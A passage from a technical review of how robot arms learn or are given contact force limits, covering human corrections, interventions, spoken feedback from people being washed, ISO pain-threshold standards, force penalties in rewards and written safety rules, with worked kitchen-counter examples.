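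The probabilities in the table are also hard to obtain, because harmless presses are weak evidence of a low breakage rate. Suppose the only evidence is 60 harmless presses at 9 newtons, and every breakage rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The expected risk is then 1 in 62, or 1.6%, and the loss at 9 newtons rises from 10 to 26 cents. Wiping is still better than leaving the plate unwiped. For the $100 plate, however, the loss would be about $1.71, so the arm should not wipe it yet. Wiping would become the better choice after about 250 harmless presses on plates of the same kind.

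## What corrections, interventions and spoken feedback add

A person who watches the arm, or feels it on her own skin, can sometimes narrow down a limit much sooner than collecting 250 harmless presses would. She can also react to contact that she would never demonstrate. If the arm passes 3 centimetres from the wine glass and she pushes it away, the observer gets evidence that this distance is too small, which her demonstrations had left open.

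A correction shows a direction in which the robot should have moved. An intervention takes less effort but may show only when the person decided to step in. Speech can identify the object or body part concerned, which a push usually can't. All three depend on the person noticing the contact in time, and people often don't notice forces in time.

### Turning a push into an inequality

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, describe what they believe is the first method for learning safety constraints from human feedback. Their robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short trajectory ξ, carries out the first action and then plans again. It knows the task cost *J*(ξ), which is low when the task goes well. It has to learn a constraint *g*_θ(ξ) ≤ 0 that contains unknown numbers θ. The planner minimises

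$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\kappa\,\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, so the robot keeps some distance from it. The constant κ determines how much. Learning then repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts on its current guess of θ.
2. The person pushes it in some direction *a*. The method ignores how hard or how far she pushes.
3. The method assumes that her push would, on average, lower *B* if *B* contained her own limit. It also assumes that the plan she corrected had not yet broken that limit. The true θ must therefore satisfy

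$$\big\langle a,\,-\nabla B(\xi,\theta)\big\rangle\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\theta(\xi)<0$$

4. The method discards every θ that violates either inequality. If *g* is a weighted sum of known features and θ contains the weights, both inequalities are linear, so each correction makes straight cuts through the space of possible constraints.
5. The next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into what remains.

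Suppose the only unknown is the force limit θ for the plate, somewhere between 8 and 20 newtons. The arm would press with 15 newtons if there were no limit, so let the task cost be (*F* − 15)²/2, the constraint *F* − θ ≤ 0 and κ = 6. The first guess for θ is 14 newtons, which makes the arm press with 12 newtons. The person pushes the wrist upwards. The method discards everything above 14, because if her limit were that high, she would find 12 newtons too cautious and would not push up. It also discards everything up to 12, because it assumes that the arm had not yet broken the limit. The push reduces the width of the range from 12 newtons to 2. The next guess is 13 newtons, which makes the arm press with about 11.4 newtons.

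Most of that reduction came from the assumption about timing, which can easily fail with forces. If her limit is really 10 newtons, the arm had already exceeded it when she pushed. The method would still keep only the range from 12 to 14, which excludes her limit. If she kept pushing up, the guesses would approach 12 newtons, and the arm would end up pressing with about 10.6, still too hard. Xie and colleagues expect people to use an emergency stop once the robot has left the safe region, since correcting a car after a crash is futile. But in their algorithm a stop only resets the robot and leaves θ unchanged.

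### How many corrections does this take?

Xie and colleagues prove that each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the remaining volume, where *r* is the number of unknowns (two or more). If the initial range contains a ball of acceptable answers with radius ρ, the method finds an acceptable answer within

$$K=\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho^{\,r}/V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

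corrections. Here *V*₀ is the initial volume and τ_*r* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions. Suppose each object on the counter has its own force limit, somewhere in a range of 16 newtons, and ρ is half a newton. Two objects then need at most 9 corrections, but ten need up to about 320.

The method can need far fewer corrections than the formula allows. For a simulated two-jointed arm with five unknowns, 25 to 30 were enough, compared with a limit of 69. In a simulated pendulum, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. A program generated these corrections to fit the method's assumptions, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method works when people push the wrong way.

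The method can also detect when the true setting lies outside the initial range. The guesses then move towards the edge of the range, and the algorithm reports a failure if the last guess is very close to that edge. In a test with the pendulum, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

This check may miss a constraint of the wrong kind. Suppose the person limits pressure but the robot can learn only a force limit. She pushes the arm down when it uses a large cloth and up when it uses a small one. Interpreted as corrections to a force limit, these pushes contradict each other and can shrink the remaining range to nothing in the middle, far from the edges. A late push has the same effect in the example with the 10-newton limit, where the guesses settle at 12 newtons although the range runs from 8 to 20. An engineer would have to check for this collapse separately. Xie and colleagues suggest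 choosing features by trial and error, starting with a few and adding more until the user is satisfied.

### What people taught the robots

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 people who were new to the method. In two simulated games, the participants used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a gate and a Franka arm reaching through a narrow slot. They then corrected a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a watering pot past a sink and poured. A pouring trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink.

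| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm through a slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring from a moving arm (real) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

The learned constraints applied to the drone's position and to the position and orientation of the arm's hand, and none concerned contact force. Participants touched the real arm to correct it, but the method used only the direction in which the hand moved as a result.

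Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in the user studies. In one drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and couldn't undo the error later, because the method never restores a setting it has discarded. The strict likelihood method has a similar weakness when one demonstration brushes the glass. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening the inequality slightly or filtering out likely mistakes, but leave both for future work.

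The learned constraint was also accurate only where people had corrected the robot. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. Similarly, a force limit learned while the arm wipes plates would give no information about the glass unless the arm came close enough to the glass for someone to push the arm away.

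Using only the direction of a push suits force limits in one respect, because people may know that the arm is pressing too hard, but few can tell by how many newtons. However, the direction is harder to measure. The real arm went limp when someone touched it, and the software computed the correction from how far the joints had moved. If the arm and plate are as stiff as in the earlier examples, moving the arm only 0.15 millimetres reduces the force by 3 newtons. Someone pushing the arm by hand would probably lift the cloth off the plate altogether, and the robot might interpret this as a request to avoid the plate.

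### Why a person steps in, and why she may not

A correction requires the person to know a better direction, but she can stop the arm without knowing one. Robots spend far more time running without interruption, so several methods also learn from the periods when nobody steps in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that if a person could have intervened and chose not to, the robot's actions were already good enough. They model her decision as

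$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-e\Big)$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she expects if action *a* is taken in state *s*. Her own policy is π_h, and π̂ is her mental model of what the robot will do next. She compares the two before seeing the robot's action. The effort of intervening is *e*, and the cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the difference into a probability. She is likely to step in only if her own action seems better than the robot's by more than *e*.

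Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The table applies the formula to the kitchen counter, with effort set at 3 points and the person's single obvious action at 0.

| Situation | Loss she expects if she does nothing | Chance that she intervenes |
|---|---|---|
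| The arm is about to hit the wine glass | 10 | Almost 100% |
| The arm is about to hit a plastic cup | 1 | 2% |
| The arm is heading for the wine glass, but she is 90% sure it will turn away | 1 | 2% |
| The arm is pressing on the plate much too hard, but she can't tell | 0 | 0.1% |

In the last three rows she will almost certainly do nothing, although she doesn't want any of these contacts. So even in the model, her inaction shows only that the loss she expected was not worth the effort of intervening. An observer who treats inaction as approval will make permissive errors.

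Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to train a policy rather than infer a constraint. One neural network represents the policy and another the person's mental model of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person intervenes and what she does. They tested this on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The initial policy could not do it. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved. The task involved real contact, but the policy received only camera images and the position of the robot's hand.

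In a study with 10 people on the same task, participants intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions, and better than always predicting no intervention. The advantages in four simulated tasks are weaker evidence because the simulated supervisors followed the intervention model that the method assumes.

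Korkmaz and Bıyık name two limitations of their model that matter for contact. It uses only the current state, although people may deliberately wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. The third row of the table shows what can happen when people trust the robot too much.

### Avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task

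Suppose the person stops the arm whenever it comes within 3 centimetres of the glass. A robot that learns only to avoid being stopped could wipe the plate, wipe the bare counter or stand still. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain this ambiguity mathematically. They describe a policy by the share of time *d*(*s*, *a*) that it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of an intervention, the policy's intervention rate is

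$$I(d)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible *d* form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Since the intervention rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate make up one face of this solid, which may be as small as a single corner. If each state has only one best action and the supervisor stops every other action, the face contains a single policy. If she stops only one particular mistake, the face contains a huge number of policies, including many that never do the task.

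Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor that stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF, an earlier method based on avoiding interventions alone, learned to stay away from the ground. Their own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy π₀ and maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

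The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the new policy close to π₀, and ω determines how close. The earlier policy already encoded some information about landing, so the new one learned to land without being stopped.

The ambiguity is less of a problem for learning constraints than for learning a whole policy, because the interventions only have to show what is forbidden. The reward for a clean plate can come from elsewhere. The analysis also shows that a robot should avoid some actions that nobody stopped. If the arm accelerates towards the glass so fast that it can no longer brake in time, the person will intervene whatever it does next, so the acceleration should count as forbidden too.

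### When nobody stopped the robot

Treating everything before an intervention as acceptable fails if the person reacts late. Suppose the arm keeps moving down at 10 millimetres per second after the cloth has touched the plate. If the contact stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 200 newtons per second. If the person wants no more than 13 newtons and presses the stop button a quarter of a second after the force passes that limit, it has reached 63 newtons. At 100 readings per second, the recording contains 25 readings above her limit from before she intervened. A learner that treats those readings as acceptable would allow almost five times as much force as she wants.

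Lowering the arm a hundred times more slowly would reduce the overshoot to half a newton. Interventions can therefore locate a force limit fairly well if the force rises slowly and the person can perceive it. They are much less useful for impacts, which end before anyone can react. Marking the last quarter of a second before each stop as suspect would also help, but it would include some harmless contact.

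Inattention weakens the inference in another way. Suppose the arm brushes the glass ten times and the supervisor never stops it. If she would notice and stop nine in ten brushes that she minded, all ten would go unstopped only once in 10 billion such series, so she evidently doesn't mind. If she would stop only one in five, all ten would go unstopped about 11% of the time, so the lack of stops is only weak evidence that she doesn't mind. The learner therefore needs information about how closely she was watching, much as the likelihood method needs information about how careful a demonstrator was.

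Pronovost and colleagues tested both kinds of error with the lunar lander. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Behaviour of the simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps at which it should stop the lander | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
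| Wrongly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

The results for RIFT measure whether the lander lands, not how well the method learned what the supervisor forbids, so they are less reassuring than they look. Much of the robustness comes from staying close to the earlier policy. If an earlier wiping policy presses with 25 newtons and nobody stops it, staying close to it preserves that force.

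Missed interventions did little harm here because they were random and training was long. If the supervisor misses 99% of the cases, the average penalty shrinks to a hundredth but still applies to the same behaviour. That was enough to learn from over the 2.5 million steps of a training run, but no person would supervise a kitchen robot for that long. Pronovost and colleagues did not test their method with people, who may miss the same kind of mistake every time rather than at random.

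A supervisor can't correct a force that she can't perceive. Raising the force on the plate from 9 to 25 newtons moves the cloth down by 0.8 millimetres, which she is unlikely to notice from across the kitchen. She won't intervene at either force, so even thousands of uninterrupted runs can't distinguish the two. The physicians who marked grains of puffed rice without noticing had the same problem, although they were controlling the robot themselves. A display of the measured force would help, but only if the supervisor knows how much force is too much.

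### Corrections to general-purpose policies

Work from 2026 on vision-language-action policies increasingly combines force sensing with human corrections, mostly to help the policies complete tasks. In *ForceRFT* (2026), the policy receives the wrench at the wrist and learns contact-rich tasks from task feedback and human corrections, with the stated goal of completing more of them without help. Recordings of these corrections could also contain evidence about force limits, since they show the wrench at the moment a person steps in, but the training does not aim to infer those limits.

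*ForceDelta-VLA* (2026) points out that a demonstration records only the final action, without separating the planned motion from the adjustment to contact. When a person corrects a running policy, the planned action is known, so the difference between it and the corrected action is the person's adjustment. However, the corrections that *ForceDelta-VLA* uses come from another neural network, so they contain no new human judgment about acceptable force.

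*FAWAM* (2026) uses human corrections and treats uncorrected contact as acceptable. An operator watches a real arm and corrects it through a second, hand-held arm when the contact looks abnormal. The network learns to reproduce these corrections and to make none where the operator did not intervene. The system can transmit forces to the operator's hand, but while the policy is in control, the hand-held arm follows the policy's commands instead of reproducing the contact forces. This avoids vibration and a jump when the operator takes over. It also means that she can't feel excessive force through that arm before she intervenes, so the network may learn that such force needs no correction.

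Other systems make it hard to tell why a person took over. *BORA* (2026) trains a robot hand partly with a penalty for each takeover. The penalty is the same whether the operator took over because the cloth pressed too hard or because it pressed too gently. For twisting motions, the operator decides when to intervene, but a policy trained in simulation controls the fingers, so the operator does not choose the forces during the correction.

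Taking over can also cause harmful contact. If the person's fingers are in a different position from the robot's when control passes to them, the robot hand may jump to match. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) blends the person's commands with the policy's to prevent this. Compared with direct remote control, blending reduced jitter at the takeover by 99.8% and failed grasps by 87.5%. Without blending, a recording may show a force spike just after the person intervened, and a learner could wrongly infer that the person considered that force acceptable.

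### Force limits that respond to what people feel

The person a robot touches can feel forces that a supervisor can't see. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to adapt a robot that washes people in bed. To wipe an upper arm, the robot may have to reach across the body, with its forearm also resting on the stomach and shoulder. Sensors along the robot's arm measure where it touches the person and how hard.

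The robot has a comfort threshold for each body part, a force limit in newtons that it compares with the largest single contact force on that part. The system converts spoken feedback into a body part and a request for a small or large decrease or increase. For example, it converts "my stomach hurts a bit" into the abdomen and a small decrease. A person can therefore loosen a limit as well as tighten it, which an emergency stop doesn't allow.

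Madan and colleagues also tested whether people would prefer to give a number. A robot arm touched 11 participants in a wheelchair and on a bed, and they either described how they felt or requested a change in newtons. Ten preferred describing it, and participants found this significantly less demanding, hurried and irritating. But a description is less precise than a number, and Madan and colleagues give no rule for how far a remark moves a threshold. Suppose the threshold for the stomach is 35 newtons, the robot is pressing with 30, and a remark is taken to mean a small decrease. If a small decrease is 10%, the threshold falls to 31.5 newtons and the robot can go on pressing exactly as before. If it is 30%, the threshold falls to 24.5 newtons and the robot has to reduce its force. A robot could also use the force at the time of the complaint, which here would place the limit below 30 newtons.

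### Which limit gives way?

Sometimes the robot can't stay within all the thresholds at once. If it lifts its forearm off the stomach, for example, it may lean harder on the shoulder. Madan and colleagues therefore rank the body parts. The controller corrects the force on the highest-ranked part first, then uses only the remaining freedom of movement for the next, so that correcting the force on the shoulder doesn't undo the correction on the stomach.

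A low-ranked threshold is therefore not strictly a contact constraint. Suppose the thresholds are 25 newtons for the stomach and 40 for the shoulder, and reducing the force on the stomach raises the force on the shoulder to 45. If the stomach ranks higher, the robot allows the extra 5 newtons. A robot with strict limits would have to move away and stop wiping the arm in that position.

The ranking comes from a learning method called LinUCB-Rank. It fills the first place with the body part that has the highest sum of estimated benefit and uncertainty bonus, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining parts. The estimates depend on the current forces, how far the hand is from its intended position, and the places already filled. The reward increases if the ranking gives the right priority to the body part the person complained about, and decreases if forces exceed the thresholds.

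The uncertainty bonus makes the method try unfamiliar rankings, which could hurt someone if it did so on a real body. After each complaint, the robot therefore follows this procedure:

1. It updates the threshold and stores the current positions and contacts.
2. It moves the arm away from the person to a safe position.
3. It sets up a simulated copy of the arm and the person in the stored state.
4. It tries out different rankings in the copy until the learning settles.
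5. It resumes the washing with the new ranking.

In their tests, learning in the copy took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the estimates improved. A copy with less accurate body shapes required 12% more feedback. That test didn't vary the body's softness, which also affects contact forces, so the copy could be less reliable for force than the result suggests.

In simulated bed baths, the arm touched seven body regions along four paths, for three simulated users with different preferences. The learned ranking led to significantly fewer threshold violations than a fixed ranking or one that always prioritised the largest violation. Madan and colleagues also had a real arm reach through a maze of upright cylinders, each representing a body part. When the arm exceeded a threshold, it withdrew, learned a new ranking and continued towards its goal.

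### Where the first thresholds come from

The robot needs initial limits before anyone has complained. Madan and colleagues surveyed 98 people aged 32 to 77, 49 of whom reported a disability. Participants saw a sketch of a soft, human-like household robot and used a body outline with 37 regions to mark where it could touch them for practical help, in emergencies and to show sympathy. They chose arms and hands most often, with 779 selections, and hardly ever chose the buttocks or genitals. For heavier support, they mainly chose the back.

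The survey asked where a robot may touch people, not how hard. To obtain forces, Madan and colleagues combined the answers with published pain limits:

$$f^{\max}(b)=0.7\;f^{\text{pain}}(b)\;\frac{n_b}{n_{\max}}$$

Here *f*^pain(*b*) is the pain limit for body part *b*, *n_b* is how often people selected it, and *n*_max is the count for the most popular part. If the most popular part and one selected half as often both have a pain limit of 100 newtons, their thresholds are 70 and 35 newtons. The formula assumes that the robot should press half as hard where half as many people accept contact. This is a cautious start, but the survey doesn't show that comfort and popularity are proportional. Someone may let a robot support her back but not want it to press there at all when her back hurts.

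### What the bathing study tested

Eight people without visible mobility limitations then let a real robot wipe ground coffee off an arm and a leg. They lay still, as if they had limited mobility, and spoke up when contact became uncomfortable. Madan and colleagues compared the learned ranking with the rule that gives priority to the largest violation. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

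| | Largest violation first | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Perceived safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants preferred the learned ranking. Safety and comfort ratings were already high with the simpler rule and rose by less than half of their standard deviations. The largest improvement was in how well the robot washed. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but the learned ranking did well on the second attempt. With so few people, the study shows that the system works in a realistic setting, but not that it makes contact noticeably more comfortable.

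The study also compared two ways of ranking, so it does not show how closely the thresholds matched the forces that each participant would accept. Several parts of the system come from elsewhere:

| Part of the system | Source |
|---|---|
| Ranking of body parts | Starts from the survey, then learned from feedback and simulated trials |
| Thresholds | Start from pain limits and the survey, then adjusted after feedback |
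| Size of each adjustment | Assumed |
| Path of the robot's hand | Recorded in advance by remote control |
| Forces in the simulated trials | Calculated from a model of the body |

The person being touched may not report harm. Someone with reduced feeling in her legs may not notice a force that bruises her, and others may be unwilling to complain or unable to speak. Madan and colleagues plan to work with people who have limited mobility, for whom these differences matter more than they did for the eight participants. They also think feedback is ambiguous enough that a robot should sometimes ask when it is uncertain. When a person requests more force, the robot needs an upper limit that the person can't override, such as the limits in safety standards for contact with people.

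## Written contact rules and learned limits compared

A limit that the person being washed can't override has to come from something other than her own reactions, and engineers can take it from a safety standard. Such a limit is a written contact rule, which an engineer, a standards committee or the makers of a benchmark set in advance instead of inferring it from behaviour. Like learned limits, the best-supported numbers in the standard come from people's reactions.

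### How a standard turns pain into a number

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard. The load must not exceed the level at which pain begins, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. The specification lists limits for 29 places on the body.

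Each part of the body needs several limits. According to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, force limits apply to blunt contact and pressure limits to semi-sharp contact. The basic values are for a robot that slowly clamps a body part, and the engineer multiplies them by a scaling factor for an impact. The specification doesn't allow impacts to the head or neck.

Force and pressure limits are both necessary, because a hand under the sharp corner of a steel finger could be within its force limit but far above its pressure limit.

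The pressure limits come from experiments. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how researchers pressed on 100 volunteers and measured the force and pressure distribution. Each volunteer pushed a button when the load reached their pain threshold. Experts then selected values for the standards from the spread of results.

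That selection requires someone to judge how many people the limit should protect, and more data can't replace that judgement. Suppose pain in the palm begins at 20 newtons per square centimetre for the most sensitive tenth of people and at 35 for the median person. Contact at a limit of 35 would hurt half of all people, and contact at a limit of 20 would still hurt a tenth.

The force limits for blunt contact had weaker support because, as DGUV notes, they were preliminary values from a literature survey that nobody had verified in experiments with people. DGUV therefore funded tests on more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for clamping. Fraunhofer IFF used the results to calculate new force and pressure limits for all 29 places on the body.

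The volunteer's button resembles the stop button of a person supervising a robot, but its signals are easier to interpret because the experimenters controlled the load, measured the force and knew exactly which contact each signal was about. The volunteers were also paying attention to pain. If they didn't press the button, that was much better evidence that a contact was acceptable than if someone supervising a robot from across the kitchen didn't press stop.

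ISO's 2016 text, *Robots and robotic devices*, puts the limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance rather than requirements. The newer ISO 10218-2:2025, on industrial robot applications, contains pressure and force limits for both clamping and impacts, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The Robot Report says the revision incorporates the 2016 specification, which was previously separate, although ISO (2025) still describes the two documents as complementary.

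The 2016 specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, but ISO (2016) says its principles can be useful elsewhere. A bathing robot can therefore borrow the idea of a pain limit for each body part. Such a limit would protect someone who has little feeling in her legs, because it is based on other people's pain. However, a frail person may bruise at a load that a healthy volunteer doesn't find painful. The limits also don't cover how hard a robot may press on a plate.

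### Force caps inside a reward

Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, often put a written force limit into the reward. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for an arm that picks small objects from a person's open palm, where some contact with the hand is unavoidable. Its limit of 50 newtons comes from earlier research on human discomfort.

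When the gripper touches the hand with force *F*, the safety part of the reward is

$$r_s=\begin{cases}F_\tau\left(1-\dfrac{F}{F_\tau}\right) & \text{if } F\le F_\tau\\[2ex] -F_\tau\,\dfrac{F-F_\tau}{F_\tau} & \text{if } F>F_\tau\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } F_\tau=50\text{ N}$$

The line that rewards gentle contact and the line that penalizes hard contact both simplify to *F*_τ − *F*, so each additional newton lowers the reward by the same amount below the limit as above it. The limit is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty per newton, which has the drawbacks described at the start of this report.

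In the version that Mulkana and colleagues chose, each newton subtracts 2 points and reaching the object adds 500. Lowering the limit to 20 newtons would subtract 60 points from every contact, whatever its force, so the robot would not favour gentle contact any more strongly. If we ignore the smaller terms, contact still adds points overall until the force reaches 300 newtons.

The penalty nevertheless worked well in simulation. With a reward only for reaching the object, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding the penalty reduced this to 13%. The final version gave the penalty more weight and added terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand. It exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2% of runs and succeeded in about 87%.

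Mulkana and colleagues then tested a real arm in 360 handovers with 12 people. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons every time, and below 7 in 95% of trials. This is good evidence that the robot was gentle, but the force never came near the 50-newton limit, so the trials don't show how well the limit would work. The participants also helped, since they had instructions to be cautious and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup.

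The real arm had a second written rule, which capped the kinetic energy of its hand at 0.3 joules. For a moving mass of 0.93 kg, this means a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. A filter between the policy and the motors slowed any faster command. Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy cap guarantees a contact force of at most 50 newtons, but this depends on what the arm hits. If all the energy *E* goes into compressing a surface with stiffness *k*, the peak force is

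$$F_{\text{peak}}=\sqrt{2Ek}$$

The peak force is 50 newtons if it takes about 4 newtons to press the surface in by a millimetre. It is about 110 newtons for the arm and plate in the earlier examples, which are about five times as stiff. The energy cap also doesn't prevent the arm from slowly crushing a trapped hand, because a slow arm has almost no kinetic energy.

An older example is *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator for robots that feed, dress and bathe people. Its reward subtracts seven fixed-weight penalties that the paper describes as human preferences. Forces above 10 newtons near the target, such as the mouth, have a weight of 0.05, force elsewhere on the body has a weight of 0.01, and spilling food or water on the person has a weight of 1.

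These weights determine how much force is worth using to prevent a spill, but don't set a maximum. Erickson and colleagues separately limited the strength of the robot's motors to make high forces less likely. Unlike the penalties, this limit still applies when pressing harder would earn more reward.

### Rules about order and damage

A written rule need not mention force. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states rules for 200 simulated household tasks in temporal logic, which Cho and colleagues' method also uses to express what it learns. Besides "always", the rules use "weak until", which requires a condition to hold until something else happens, or to the end if it never does.

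For example, a robot must not lift a jar until its lid is closed. The ordinary "until" also requires the lid to be closed eventually, while "weak until" lets the robot leave the lid open as long as it never lifts the jar.

Software converts each rule into a small state machine that reads the simulator at every time step. If a run breaks a rule, the machine enters a state it can't leave, and the record shows which rule was broken and when. Anyone with the recording can repeat the check, because the judgement doesn't involve a neural network.

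Most of the rules forbid a consequence, such as toppling, dropping or spilling something. In one family of tasks, the robot must also never touch the food. An engineer can forbid toppling a glass without knowing how much force it takes. However, if the arm brushes the glass and it wobbles but stays upright, the run counts as safe. Peng and colleagues also use these rules to select training data, keeping 8,000 demonstrations that finished the task without a violation. These can include demonstrations that were safe by chance.

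Vision-language-action policies were tested before and after training on the selected demonstrations. Before training, the robot broke no rule in 78 to 83% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those runs it never touched any object in the task. Of all the runs in which it did touch one, it broke a rule in 30 to 54%.

Training raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. Among runs with contact, the violation rate fell to between 21% and 42%. For the policy π0, however, the overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because the robot touched things much more often after training, so that rate alone would make the untrained policy look better.

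The rules were harder to apply on a real arm, where an operator had to judge the runs because the state machines need information from the simulator. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in 12 matched conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for violations, so this simulation was a poor guide to how often a robot would break the same rules in reality.

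### Where each kind of limit fails on the counter

An engineer could tell the arm to touch nothing except the plate. This rule protects the wine glass, requires no demonstrations and is easy to understand. But it also forbids pushing the sponge, so the arm takes the slow detour to the rinsing bowl and leaves part of the plate dirty. The engineer can make an exception for sponges, but will need another when someone leaves a tea towel or a wooden spoon in the way.

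A learned limit can work for the sponge but not for the plate. Suppose the arm learns from remote operators who push the sponge aside freely but press on the plate with 25 newtons because they can't feel how hard they are pressing. If none of their plates happen to break, the arm will learn to accept that force and will go on to break one plate in twenty. The written rule wouldn't have prevented this either, because it doesn't limit how hard the arm may press on the plate.

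Both approaches make assumptions about new objects. If someone puts a porcelain saucer on the counter, a robot with a list of permitted objects won't touch it. A robot with a list of forbidden objects may push it onto the floor if the list names only the glass. A robot with learned limits may treat the saucer as a small plate and press on it with 9 newtons, though nobody has shown that it can withstand that force.

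| Question | Written rule | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it? | Anyone who can read the rule | Anyone, if it is a number or a short formula, but hardly anyone if it is a neural network |
| Who can contest it? | People who can persuade the engineer or committee | People whose demonstrations or corrections the robot accepts |
| What happens with a new object? | A default applies until someone extends the rule | The robot applies what it learned from objects it considers similar |
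| What data does it need? | Tests of what causes harm, although engineers sometimes do without them | Human behaviour, and usually force recordings and assumptions about what people want |
| Which error is likely? | Conservative if the rule lists permitted contacts, permissive if it lists forbidden ones | Permissive if people pressed too hard without noticing, conservative if the robot avoids whatever nobody demonstrated |
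| Can someone certify it? | Yes, for some industrial contact with people | Possibly, if the limit stays fixed and the robot recognises what it is touching |

A learned limit of 9 newtons is as easy to read as a written one, but it can be harder to challenge because the reader may have to search the recordings to find out why it is 9. If the method uses the largest recorded force, the limit comes from one recording, and someone can check whether that recording should count. There may be no such recording if a neural network learned the limit from 50,000 time steps.

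A written rule can be slow to change. Nine years passed between the 2016 specification and the 2025 revision, whereas a robot that learns from complaints can lower its contact limit for the stomach within seconds. But it can learn an incorrect limit just as quickly, possibly without anyone checking the change.

Certification is easier for written limits because the tests already exist. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) specifies how to measure forces and pressures during human-robot contact and how to calibrate the instruments. ISO/TS 15066 gives stiffness values for the measuring devices. For manufacturers in the EU, CEN's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) describes the newer standard as one voluntary way to meet the essential requirements of the Machinery Directive, once it is cited in the Official Journal.

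In principle, a laboratory could test a fixed learned limit the same way it tests one set by a committee, for example by measuring whether a robot stays below 20 newtons on the hand. If the learned limit can change later, the laboratory would have to test the highest value the limit could reach. It would also have to test how well the robot recognizes objects, because a certified limit for plates doesn't protect a wine glass that the robot mistakes for a plate.

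### Asking a model what tolerates contact

Nobody has measured a force limit or recorded demonstrations for most household objects. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can at least guess which ones are fragile. Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, use such guesses to plan how an arm reaches an object in a cluttered scene:

1. Software outlines the objects in a camera image and numbers them.
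2. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gives each object a cost from 0 to 10. In one scene, it gave a wine glass 8 and a toy bear 3.
3. The planner may push objects with a cost of 5 or less.
4. For each point on the edge of such an object, the method samples slightly different pushes and checks whether the object would hit something else.
5. A search algorithm looks for the cheapest combination of moving, turning the gripper and pushing.

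The fourth step matters because a harmless object can knock over a fragile one. The method combines the object's cost *M* with a safety score *f* between 0 and 1 for the push:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)(10-10f)$$

Suppose the sponge has a cost of 2 and α is 0.5. Pushing it away from the wine glass has a safety score of 0.9, which gives a combined cost of 1.5. Pushing it towards the glass has a safety score of 0.2, which gives a combined cost of 5. The planner multiplies the combined cost by ten and adds 8 points for any push, so the first push totals 23 points and the second 58. Moving freely adds 1 point per unit of distance, so the arm will take a fairly long detour to avoid the second push.

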